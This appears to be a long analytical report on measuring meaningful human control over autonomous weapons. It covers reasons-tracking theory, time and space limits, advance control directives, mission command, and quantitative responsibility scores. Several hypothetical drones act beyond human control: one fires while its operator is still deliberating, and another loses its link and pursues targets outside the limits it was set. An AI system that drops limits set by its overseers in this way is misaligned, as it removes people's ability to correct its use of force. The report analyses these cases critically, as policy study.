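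The difference is large for the drone. Suppose the operator had approved the strike believing that only fighters were nearby. By firing, the drone would have tracked the operator's motivating reason perfectly. But the presence of six noncombatants was a normative reason not to fire, whether or not anyone knew of it, and the drone would not have responded to that reason.

But switching to normative reasons creates a new problem for the table's middle column. If the deaths of six people count against a strike, they count against it for the operator, the planner and the developers alike. Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral. An agent-relative reason belongs to someone in particular, such as a man's reason to visit a woman because she is his mother. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, listing the normative reasons that a drone tracked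 cannot show whose reasons they were.

Veluwenkamp illustrates the problem with a system that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. The goal is admirable, but it does not help identify who is responsible if the system kills someone unjustly. This is awkward for Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who wanted to identify the holders of reasons partly to determine who is in control.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the Delft theory can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which conflicts with many ethical theories. They can settle for motivating reasons, but then they can no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza's justification and need a new one. Or they can use tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility, which Veluwenkamp prefers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also treats the worry as real for any account that bases responsibility on tracking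 alone.

Kozlovski doubts that machines should respond only to normative reasons. In Kozlovski's example, a gambling addict tells a car to drive to a casino, planning to gamble away a child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it's far from clear that the car should refuse. This is a good point about cars, but it applies poorly to weapons. People have some claim to make bad decisions about their own lives, but that claim doesn't extend to an operator's decisions about who dies.

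The best reply for weapons is probably to list motivating and normative reasons separately. Motivating reasons show what each person wanted and whether the drone did it, while normative reasons show whether the strike should have gone ahead. A mismatch between the two lists suggests that someone made a mistake, such as the planner's apparent belief that remote places are empty.

Military roles also restore some of the agent-relative reasons required for the middle column. The planner has a duty to find out who lives in the area, and the operator has a duty to check the specific target. Armed forces assign these duties to particular people, and an investigator can list them by holder, even if they matter only for their results, as a utilitarian would say.

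### When reasons do not settle the matter

Even a complete list of good reasons may not settle a choice. Kozlovski uses the term "reasons underdetermination" for choices in which the reasons make neither option better, nor the two equally good. The standard example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but for most people it would not.

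Kozlovski uses a military example to argue against the proximity scale. Some soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages, poor conditions or overlong service. Commanders have historically responded to mutinies with anything from negotiation to execution, and the officer in charge has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A designer could in principle give every factor a "proximity value" and calculate the ideal response, but Kozlovski considers the idea absurd because the calculation would need a unit of measurement that may not exist. Even with enough information and computing power, the officer may have several defensible responses and no best one.

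The operator in Trabucco's scenario may have faced such a choice. Letting the vehicle go would leave its occupants free to fight later, perhaps against people in the town, while striking it would put anyone nearby at risk. An operator who is still deliberating after 12 seconds may have fully understood these reasons and found that they did not settle the matter, so the delay does not necessarily mean that the operator is slow.

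The criticism applies to the two rules but not to the scale itself. The scale gives only an order, which needs no unit, and placing the planner's reasons further from the shot than the operator's does not assign a weight to either. The rules turn distance into priority, so they give the drone a definite instruction even when the reasons favour neither option.

Kozlovski outlines two ways of choosing in such cases, but leaves open whether either would fit the Delft theory. One is to replace a vague standard with a more precise version, even if the choice of version is somewhat arbitrary. The planner could have defined "remote" as at least 500 metres from the nearest home. A limit of 400 metres would have been just as defensible, and either would have ruled out a strike 14 metres from a residential area.

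The other way comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that when two options are "on a par", a person can commit to one and thereby create a new reason to choose it. Only a person can make such a commitment, but a drone could carry out one that a commander had made beforehand, such as never to strike when it is unclear who is nearby. The drone in the scenario fired while the operator was still deliberating, which took away the operator's chance to make a commitment.

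Kozlovski also mentions a proposal that AI systems should give no recommendation when reasons don't settle a choice, and notes that such systems would be of little use if these choices are common. An armed drone that followed the proposal would presumably hold its fire in such cases. That policy would again favour missed strikes over wrong ones, which is defensible, but the drone's designers would have to choose it openly.

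### A map without a threshold

The ordering shows whose reasons a weapon tracked, which helps in deciding what to fix. In Trabucco's case, requiring the operator's approval would fix the problem in the first row of the table but would not make the drone more responsive to the planner's wish to spare civilians. A wide margin around residential areas would do more to fulfill that wish, without slowing the drone.

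Maps also allow some comparisons between weapons. If one drone responds to every relevant reason that another responds to, and to at least one more, it does better on tracking. Most pairs will be harder to compare. For example, one drone might never fire without approval but be unable to tell civilians from fighters, while another recognises civilians reliably but fires when it gets no answer. Each responds to a reason that the other doesn't. The scale shows which of these reasons is more proximal, but not which drone is under more human control.

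The scale also does not set a threshold for meaningful human control. Tracking comes in degrees, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave it to policy-makers to decide which reasons a given system should track. Trabucco reports that there is no consensus on the threshold. A government that wanted to permit one of the two imaginary drones and forbid the other would have to set the threshold itself, in law or policy, and defend it on grounds other than distance.

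## Distance in time, space and number of attacks

The proximity scale ranks reasons but has no unit. Time in hours, area in square kilometres and the number of attacks are simpler measures of how close a person stands to what a weapon does. Each starts from the last human decision, which is the final human choice that affects whether a particular use of force happens. The three measures are how long before the use of force that decision was made, how large an area the weapon could search in the meantime, and how many attacks followed from the decision.

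In 2021 the ICRC asked states to limit the "duration, geographical scope and scale of use" of any autonomous weapon they did not prohibit, partly so that a person could still judge each specific attack. The ICRC (2026) has since asked for the same limits in a new treaty, and UN drafts contain similar ones.

Measuring distance in time requires identifying the last human decision, which can be difficult. In Trabucco's scenario, the operator was still deliberating when the drone fired, so the last human decision was the launch or the planner's authorisation, perhaps hours earlier. If the operator had watched the vehicle and chosen to let the strike go ahead, the last decision would have come seconds before the strike.

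*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control partly by a second interval, the time between an action becoming visible to the state that deployed the weapon and the action becoming irreversible. The score runs from 0, when the two moments coincide, to 1, when they are hours or more apart. A long gap is good here because it gives people time to step in. A drone that circles for ten hours and fires within a second of finding a target does badly on both intervals, because the human decision is ten hours old and nobody can stop the shot.

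Distance in space also has two meanings. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, distinguishes a user's physical distance from uncertainty about where within an area the force will fall. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone may choose the exact target from thousands of kilometres away, while the user of an autonomous weapon may be close by and not know what it will hit, or where, or when.

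### Why delay matters

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, traces an action from the decision to its consequences. An expert archer who senses the wind and waits for a lull before shooting has meaningful control. A novice may want to hit the bullseye just as much but shoots rashly and lacks the skill to guide the arrow there. Once the arrow is in the air, even the expert depends on the wind. Control over a projectile therefore depends on how long it takes to reach its target and on what could go wrong on the way.

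Devitt then imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to the path the archer chose. In Devitt's view, a human no longer controls this arrow, but it still follows human intent, like a Tomahawk cruise missile flying to a target that a person selected. A child might walk into the targeted building during the flight. For most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, because whoever fired acted on the best knowledge available. It seems just for a projectile to detect the child and abort, but Devitt leaves open whether a projectile that could do so would still be under meaningful human control.

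In this example, the decision was worse on impact than at launch because a child had come near the building. If nobody had, it would have been just as good, however long the flight. Boulanin and colleagues similarly argue that the lawfulness of an attack depends on whether the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings still hold. A warship is a military target by nature and remains one while the weapon searches for it, but a house used by enemy soldiers stops being one when they leave. A weapon that attacks only warships can therefore safely act on an older decision than one that attacks houses.

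Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. On one view, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. If a weapon loiters for ten hours before firing, the attack is very short on the first view and ten hours long on the second. The second view is more useful for measuring control, because it counts the attack from a person's action.

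### How fast a decision goes out of date

None of these writers gives a number for how fast a decision goes out of date. A simple model, developed for this report, shows what that number would depend on. Suppose that changes big enough to alter the person's judgement occur at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. In a short interval *dt*, the chance of such a change is about *r dt*, so the chance of no such change is about 1 − *r dt*. Multiplying the chances of no such change across all the intervals in *T* hours gives exp(−*rT*), the chance that nothing has happened in that time that would alter the person's judgement.

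| Rate of change | After half an hour | After two hours | After ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.2 per hour, such as a road with some traffic | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| *r* = 0.01 per hour, such as an empty sea | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Both rates are invented, but the table shows that a decision about the sea is as reliable after ten hours as one about the road after half an hour, because reliability depends only on the product *rT*. A commander who wanted a 95% chance that the picture was still accurate could let the weapon run for about 15 minutes on the road and about five hours at sea. A single time limit for both would be too long for the road or needlessly short for the sea.

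The same model covers area and number of attacks. If changes are equally likely everywhere, doubling the area that a weapon may search doubles *r*, which has the same effect as doubling the time. Suppose a weapon strikes ten targets, each half an hour after a person last checked it, with *r* = 0.2 for each. The person's information about any one target has a 0.90 chance of still being correct. If the changes are independent, the chance that the information about all ten is still correct is only exp(−1), or 0.37. This is a reason to limit how many attacks may follow from one decision, even when each attack looks safe by itself.

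The rate also depends on what the person assumed. The assumption that a tank is at the crossroads becomes false when the tank drives off, but the assumption that every tracked vehicle in the valley is military holds until a farmer brings in a tractor. The controls that Boulanin and colleagues recommend affect different parts of the formula. Time limits cap *T*. Restricting targets to objects such as warships, or using barriers and warnings to keep civilians out, lowers *r*. Supervision resets the elapsed time whenever someone checks the scene. Boulanin and colleagues think supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

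The model assumes a constant rate, so it doesn't account for market days, rush hours or enemies who react. In the Just Security case, the tanks scattered within 20 minutes of the sighting. If tanks in a war zone move every half hour on average, *r* is 2 and a 20-minute-old sighting has about an even chance of still being accurate. The first strike may itself raise the rate, because survivors flee and rescuers arrive. The model also covers only whether something has changed, not how many people the change puts at risk.

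It also assumes that the picture was right to begin with. If the picture had an 80% chance of being right at launch, that chance falls to about 72% after half an hour at *r* = 0.2, and no time limit could raise it above 80%. Sensor error is a separate problem, because a weapon that mistakes bulldozers for tanks will do so even a second after launch. A hundred drones with the same software can all make the same mistake, so a calculation that treats their errors as independent will badly understate the risk of many wrong strikes at once.

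### Limits set before launch

If limits can keep both *r* and *T* low, a commander may not need anyone to watch the weapon. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, argued that using an autonomous weapon replaces a human decision made "live" with a decision process that humans specified earlier and encoded in software, not with a machine's decision.

Nathan Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026; online November 2025) defends this view for off-the-loop weapons. Wood starts with an office thermostat set to 72°F. It turns the heating up and down by itself, but the person who set it controls the temperature.

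A smarter thermostat might sense how warm its owner feels and cool the room when the owner wears a thick sweater. A colleague with a medical condition who comes to a meeting there may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat can't respond to this moral reason to keep the room warmer, and the owner can change the setting only early in the morning. Wood maintains that the owner is still in control and has merely neglected an obligation. If so, people can control a machine that doesn't respond to their moral reasons, which is an objection to tracking.

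Commanders have many more settings to choose from. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away, and a programmer can make it switch itself off after an hour. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell them from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The commander can keep it away from building sites and send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. The commander can also require a match from a visual camera, or load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never strike.

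Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that people need to be in the policy loop but need not be in the firing loop. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and sends a weapon that can do it, the weapon extends the soldier's will. This is true even if the weapon hits a bulldozer, provided the soldier understood the risk. In the same way, a grenade extends the will of a soldier who throws it into a building that might contain civilians.

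Software that recommends targets can have the opposite effect. People who simply defer to its recommendations no longer exercise their own will, although a human still approves every strike. Wood doesn't think all such software works this way. But if any does, the time since the last human decision can be misleading, because a person who approves a strike seconds beforehand may have less control than one who carefully set the limits the night before.

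By Wood's definition, control is hard to lose. Wood holds that people who fire blindly into the air control the gun, though not where each bullet lands, and use that control criminally. Boulanin and colleagues want people to control the effects of an attack, and by that standard the blind shooter has very little control. Wood comes closer to their position elsewhere, writing that a weapon is under control if its user can reasonably foresee what it will bring about and knows how to narrow the possibilities. That is a better standard for weapons, but it's doubtful that the blind shooter meets it.

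The need to foresee the outcome also makes time matter again. Wood accepts that precautions will probably need to be more extensive as the distance in time and space between release and impact grows. He wants narrow limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. His argument therefore supports unsupervised weapons mainly where the commander can keep *rT* small.

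### The case for judging each attack

Article 36 asked for meaningful control over individual attacks. Wood calls requiring direct control over each attack a ban in disguise. Such a requirement would rule out defences against incoming missiles, which often work too fast for a person to take part, and perhaps even a bomb that splits into several warheads with different targets. Wood adds that "attack" in the laws of war can mean a larger operation of many strikes, so a commander need not make a new decision for each explosion.

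Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) take a position between the two. They call the Dutch approach "deeply problematic" because it leaves a weapon without human restraint after deployment, especially where civilians are present. But they doubt that one rule suits every weapon, since milder forms of control may be enough for some defensive systems and for weapons in very limited surroundings. The model supports this position, because another look at the scene adds almost nothing when *r* is close to zero, while a high *r* would require a time limit so short that someone might as well watch.

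Some changes in a target's military value cannot be seen at the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats context-specific human assessments as a requirement of the laws of war, and the context includes the rest of the war. A bridge may lose its military value because an army 50 kilometres away has retreated, although the bridge and its surroundings look the same. Neither better sensors on the weapon nor a smaller search area would help. Wood could answer that a short time limit would help, which is reasonable if such changes are usually slow.

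Mercy is harder to plan in advance. Boulanin and colleagues point out that soldiers can spare people whom the law allows them to kill. An autonomous weapon fires when its sensor data match the target profile, which removes this choice unless a supervisor has the time and the means to veto the shot. A programmer could make the weapon hold its fire at the sight of a white flag, but nobody can list every occasion for restraint. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do, and lowering *r* cannot resolve this kind of objection.

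Wood's best reply is that long-range artillery, fire-and-forget missiles and anti-tank mines already take away the last chance to reconsider, and few people think these weapons are wrong in themselves. The reply is strong for shells and missiles, which usually arrive within minutes, but weaker for mines, which can wait for years. Armies put up fences and warning signs around anti-personnel mines as limits set beforehand, but Boulanin and colleagues report that these failed to protect civilians adequately, and a 1997 treaty banned the mines. The treaty did not ban anti-tank mines, which suggests that a limit on the type of target can work better than a fence over long delays.

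*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement that people may exercise their judgement before deployment, but argues that every use of force should involve a minimum of human agency. Limits on time, area and the number of attacks can help people exercise judgement but can't guarantee it, because a commander can set a one-hour limit without thinking about what might happen in that hour.

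### Advance control directives

What a commander considers beforehand matters more if an enemy jams the link to a weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes a limited, "last mile" form of autonomy in which people decide in advance what a weapon may do if it loses contact with its operators.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a formal document for such cases, the advance control directive. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding when they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would authorise a weapon's future behaviour for a period when no human can intervene. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, including the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible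 for which function. The weapon would also keep records for later review.

The planning matters as much as the document commanders sign. Before signing, they would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. They would slow down fast operations, such as cyber defence, and speed up slow ones, such as undersea patrols, so that they could follow each decision at a human pace. Devitt compares authorising a mission to giving informed consent. A commander given only part of the relevant information could not validly authorise the mission, just as a misled patient can't validly consent to treatment.

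A directive does not shorten *T* but can lower *r*, because a change that the directive covers no longer makes the decision out of date. If the commander has directed a drone to withdraw when a civilian vehicle appears, the decision still holds when one does. This works only if the commander thought of the change beforehand and the drone can detect it.

Devitt warns of plenty of evidence that medical directives often don't improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly and in ways that nobody discussed. Some directives have been useful, for instance for patients with dementia. War is at least as unpredictable as illness, but Devitt hopes that planning will work for a limited set of functions, since people can restrict what a machine does and it won't revise its decisions.

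The analogy is also weak because patients decide about their own bodies, while commanders decide about other people's. In reply to the related objection that commanders risk nothing by signing, Devitt points to their legal and moral responsibility and the psychological harm they may suffer if things go wrong. These risks may make commanders careful, but they don't give the people near a target any say. Devitt claims only that any autonomous weapon whose use is justified ought to have a directive, not that having one makes a weapon acceptable.

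### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the word "control" altogether. The paper treats meaningful human control as direct oversight with the power to intervene, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming and which gives up much of a machine's speed. Its alternative is mission command, a practice with Prussian origins that many Western armies endorse. The commander states the mission's purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve the result.

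They borrow the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt, whose commander authorises bounded actions for a range of scenarios. Their own commander instead gives a machine an intent and expects it to use initiative. The machine may divide up its mission and delegate the parts to other machines, so several delegations might separate the last human decision from a shot.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to report back, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. Its message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without an answer. The commander hears about it partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative expected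 of a good human subordinate, because it served the commander's intent to save the soldier.

The same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a commander confines a drone to one valley for one hour to destroy a group of tanks. The tanks flee into the next valley, the drone loses its link, and it follows them because that serves the commander's intent. The drone has dropped the limits that tied its strikes to the commander's judgement, which covered only the first valley, and nobody can correct it while the link is down.

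Hepworth and colleagues recognise that machines that use force need high assurance, and they want constraints that reflect law and ethics as well as the mission. A safer version of their proposal would let a machine that has lost contact relax its limits on route or delay, but never its limits on where, when and at what it may fire. "Command" over the use of force would then mean much the same as the limits set in advance that Wood and Devitt describe.

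## Scores for how much a person contributes to the outcome

A commander can confine a drone to one valley for one hour and still have little influence on which vehicle it hits. Three measures quantify how much a person contributes to the outcome. The cascade model comes from research on self-driving cars. The Responsibility Quantification model comes from two engineers in Tel Aviv, who applied it to an autonomous weapon. Degree of responsibility comes from the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. The weapon examples for the cascade model and degree of responsibility are hypothetical.

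### The cascade model

The cascade model scores how well a system meets the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand both the system and their own responsibility. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and four colleagues devised the model in 2019 and describe it in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022).

Its inputs are judgements. An assessor lists everyone who might control the car, such as the driver and the designers, and marks each of them on a six-point scale, with 5 the top mark, for four aspects:

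1. exerting operational control
2. human involvement
3. ability to understand and use the system
4. ability to understand their moral responsibility for it

One way to find the people to list is to break the system into its core components and follow the chain of control through them. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) do this for automated driving in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, where the components are mainly those of the vehicle and the driver.

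For each aspect, the assessor keeps only the highest mark that anyone received, on the reasoning that one fully capable person may be enough. The assessor then works down the list, each time keeping the lower of the current aspect's mark and the score carried over from above. If *s*(*p*, *a*) is person *p*'s mark on aspect *a*, the result is

score = min over *a* of [ max over *p* of *s*(*p*, *a*) ]

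The lowest of the four marks always determines the result, so the order of the aspects does not affect it. The order only shows at which step control was lost.

The researchers tried the model on a car that either a person or software can drive. The score was 5 for operational control, then dropped to 4 for human involvement and 2 for the two kinds of understanding, giving the car a final score of 2 out of 5. They gave the 5 and the 4 to the car's control software, although their rule counts only people. The upper half of the list therefore seems to measure little more than whether something is driving and where people are involved.

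Using the lowest mark as the overall score is sensible because an average would let an excellent understanding of the technology make up for having no sense of responsibility. An average would also treat the gap between a 1 and a 2 as equal to the gap between a 4 and a 5, although nobody has shown that these gaps are equal.

Taking the highest mark separately for each aspect causes trouble, because different people can supply different marks. An assessor might mark the programmer and the commander in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a responsibility gap as follows:

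| | Understands the weapon | Understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Commander | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Highest mark** | **5** | **5** | **1** |

If the other two aspects also get a 5, the cascade gives this weapon full marks, even though Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that one person must have both kinds of understanding. Taking each person's lower mark first, and then the highest of those marks, fixes this and gives 1. The corrected score can never exceed the original, because nobody's lowest mark is higher than the best mark on any aspect.

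The cascade also covers only tracing. For tracking, Calvert and Mecacci wrote equations for a car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while keeping to human reasons such as safety and arriving on time. They had to assume several relationships and left out others, such as how a society's values affect the risks it accepts. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) write the goal as a formula in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*. In it, the reasons built into a car approach human reasons plus a safety buffer, *b*, which might be extra time to hand over control or a request for the driver to confirm an action. Seconds and confirmation requests have no common unit, so the formula describes an aim but cannot be calculated.

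### Calvert's framework for any autonomous system

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, extends the work on cars to autonomous systems in general. The framework sorts those who can influence a machine into three levels of proximity. Calvert credits the cascade with providing a tangible score, but the new framework does not include one.

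The central level contains the machine and its user, with any remote supervisor at its edge. The next level contains designers, manufacturers, user training and the surroundings in which the machine operates. The outermost level contains governments, regulators and society. For an armed drone, the operator would be at the centre, the manufacturer and the training school one level out, and the defence ministry and its weapon reviewers beyond them.

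Arrows on the map show how control can improve. When an operator learns from a near miss, or software learns from its own experience, Calvert calls it implicit proximal updating. A software patch or a new training course is explicit distal updating, because someone further away decides on it. None of the three scores includes either kind of updating, so two drones might score the same today even if only one has a manufacturer that investigates wrong strikes and corrects their causes.

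An analyst adapts the map to a field by adding the field's laws and risks, marking the points where a person must be able to step in, and checking the result with the people affected. Calvert's example is medical diagnosis, where a doctor approves the software's diagnosis before treatment and gets an alert when the software's confidence is low. Calvert criticises Jonathan Kwik's 2022 framework for autonomous weapons because the operator is the only person it includes.

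The map would help an assessor decide which people in a cascade to score, but not what scores to give them. Calvert reports that work on measuring meaningful human control is still under way and appears to be very specific to each field.

### The share that the machine leaves unexplained

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, replace judgements with information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain event has none. They consider how uncertain the final action still is to someone who knows everything the machine did. In their model, only the person can account for this remaining uncertainty, so its share of the total is the person's causal responsibility:

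Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / H(*Z*)

*Z* is the action that the whole system carries out. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them, and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z*, calculated as −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*). The numerator is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once the machine's variables are known.

Their weapon sorts objects into targets and non-targets, and an operator has the final word. The action then depends only on the operator's choice, *X*, and the machine matters only through its classification, *Y*. The formula becomes

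Resp(*Z*) = H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*) = [H(*X*, *Y*) − H(*Y*)] / H(*X*)

Suppose a machine recommends "fire" half the time and the operator randomly departs from its recommendation 5% of the time. The operator still fires half the time overall, so H(*X*) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.29. The score is this high because rare events carry more information, with each departure carrying 4.3 bits and each agreement only 0.07.

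The score doesn't depend on whether the departures were wise. Suppose half of the objects are real targets and the machine is wrong about 50 objects in every 1,000, split evenly between targets and non-targets. Six operators would then score as follows:

| Operator | Mistakes per 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 50 | 0 |
| Departs from it at random in 5% of cases | 95 | 0.29 |
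| Corrects each of its mistakes and changes nothing else | 0 | 0.29 |
| Ignores it and judges alone, with 50 unrelated mistakes | 50 | 0.45 |
| Tosses a coin | 500 | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 950 | 0 |

The perfect operator and the careless operator get the same score, and an operator who decides by tossing a coin scores higher than both. An operator who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the action. An operator who refuses every strike has no score, because H(*X*) is 0 and the formula divides by it.

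The operator who judges alone is the most awkward case for the formula. The machine has no influence on this operator, who still scores only 0.45 because both are usually right and therefore usually agree. The formula measures the statistical association between the two sets of decisions, which can exist without one causing the other. An operator gets a full score only if their choices are statistically independent of the machine's, which is impossible when both are competent.

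The score also doesn't account for the stakes of each decision. An operator who follows the machine 999 times and then stops it from hitting a school scores about 0.01. For someone whose job is to prevent rare disasters, a low score may mean that the machine works well and the operator steps in when it doesn't.

### The model applied to a weapon

To predict a score before anyone has used a weapon, Douer and Meyer need four inputs:

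- how common targets are
- how well the operator can tell targets from other objects
- how well the machine can do so
- how the benefits and costs of right and wrong decisions compare

Sensitivity measures the ability to tell targets from non-targets. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between how the two typically appear, and a sensitivity of 0 means pure guessing. These inputs are used to calculate how often the machine is right, when a rational operator would overrule it, and then the probabilities that go into the formula.

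In the main example, one object in five is a target. The operator scores less than 0.2 when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to 0 when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the machine is less than a third as sensitive, the operator scores close to 1. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator scores between 0.4 and 0.6 if both are good but between 0.6 and 0.8 if both are poor, because the operator has little reason to rely on a poor machine. A government that required a minimum score could therefore meet it by buying a worse machine.

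A buyer could also raise operators' scores by choosing a machine whose designers disagreed with them about acceptable risk. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator and both weigh mistakes the same way, the operator scores less than 0.1. The score rises to between 0.4 and 0.5 if the strength of evidence needed to call something a target differs by more than a factor of ten between the operator and the machine. This is because a rational operator relies less on a machine that makes the wrong trade-offs, however sensitive it is.

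The model gives the same score to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Douer and Meyer conclude that the two arrangements differ less than people think, but they acknowledge that this result depends on leaving out time. In Trabucco's scenario, the drone could fire because the operator stayed silent, but it would not have fired if it had needed the operator's approval.

Other simplifying assumptions are that the operator is rational and knows how accurate the machine is, that the operator and the machine observe unrelated features of each object, and that the situation is stable enough for past frequencies to hold. The last assumption fails in war and for software that learns. Douer and Meyer advise caution with the scores in such cases and suggest testing how much they change with the inputs.

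They conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". The model supports the narrower claim that an operator who has nothing to add to a machine's information will rarely change what the machine does. It does not show that such an operator is useless, because the score counts how often an operator departs from the machine without measuring how much good those departures do.

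### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

People may not behave as rationally as the model assumes. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested this with 60 students in Tel Aviv who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students saw each item as a rectangle and had to accept or reject it. Defective items were usually taller than good ones. A red or green light showed an automatic system's classification of the same item. Two in five items were defective, and students lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting a good one.

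Half of the students got rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and half got easier ones. Everyone worked with both a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. The researchers calculated each student's score from the decisions the student had made.

| Student | System | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
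| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The weak students with the strong system took far more responsibility than they should have. They should have overruled the system in less than 2% of cases according to the model's equations, but the thresholds they used imply that they did so in about 10%. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Their high score therefore reflects overconfidence, which a rule favoring high scores would have rewarded.

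A second experiment gave 30 weak students two strong systems. The first weighed mistakes the same way as the students' points did. The second was overcautious: it caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of the good items. The model predicted that the students' contribution scores would be 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the actual scores were 43% and 85%. As predicted, the students relied much less on the overcautious system, although its underlying ability was just as good. But they also distrusted its green lights, which marked items as good and were right 99% of the time.

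Across the six combinations of student and system, predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.98. The model put the combinations in nearly the right order, but its prediction for one of them was wrong by 34 percentage points. A regulator could make some use of the ordering to compare two designs, but could not rely on the model to check that every operator would score at least 40%, because it would have rejected a design with which real people met that threshold by making mistakes.

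The students also rated how much they had contributed. These ratings followed the measured scores closely, with a correlation of 0.94, but the students' opinion of the system affected the ratings more than their actual contribution did. They rated the responsibility of another person in the same position much like their own.

Outside observers can be harsher. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a common fault in a dairy factory. The operator had nothing unique to contribute, so the calculated score was 0, but managers and other observers assigned the operator much more responsibility. The researchers compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining events by people's character rather than their circumstances. A commander reviewing a bad strike might make the same mistake about a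 drone operator. Neither study involved weapons, danger or professional soldiers, so the size of the effect in war is unknown.

All these scores are averages over many decisions, so an operator with an average of 0.29 may have thought hard about one strike and approved the next without scrutiny. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) addresses this with three measures for past events, one for repeated use of a system and two for a single interaction. The results again depend on the system's reliability, the person's role and authority, and chance, as well as what the person did.

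### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern designed their measure for a single event whose causes are known. A person's choice is decisive if the outcome would have been different without it. The person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the choice decisive.

Suppose a strike needs approval from two of three officers, and all three approve. None of them is decisive, because the other two approvals would have been enough. If one had refused, each of the other two would have been decisive. So *k* is 1, and each officer scores 1/2. In general, if a strike needs *m* approvals and all *n* officers approve, each scores 1/(*n* − *m* + 1). Ten officers score 1/10 each if any one of them could have authorised the strike alone, and 1 each if it needed all ten.

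The scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. The three officers' scores add up to 1.5, and the ten unanimous officers' scores add up to 10. This is reasonable, since one person's guilt does not shrink because someone else is also guilty. But using the scores to divide compensation, for example, would require a further rule.

The voting rule changes the scores even if everyone behaves the same way. Adding a spare approver lowers each officer's score, and requiring unanimity raises every score to 1. Neither change means that anyone has looked at the target more carefully. Still, the lower score reflects a real weakness of spare approvals, because each officer can truthfully say that the strike would have gone ahead anyway.

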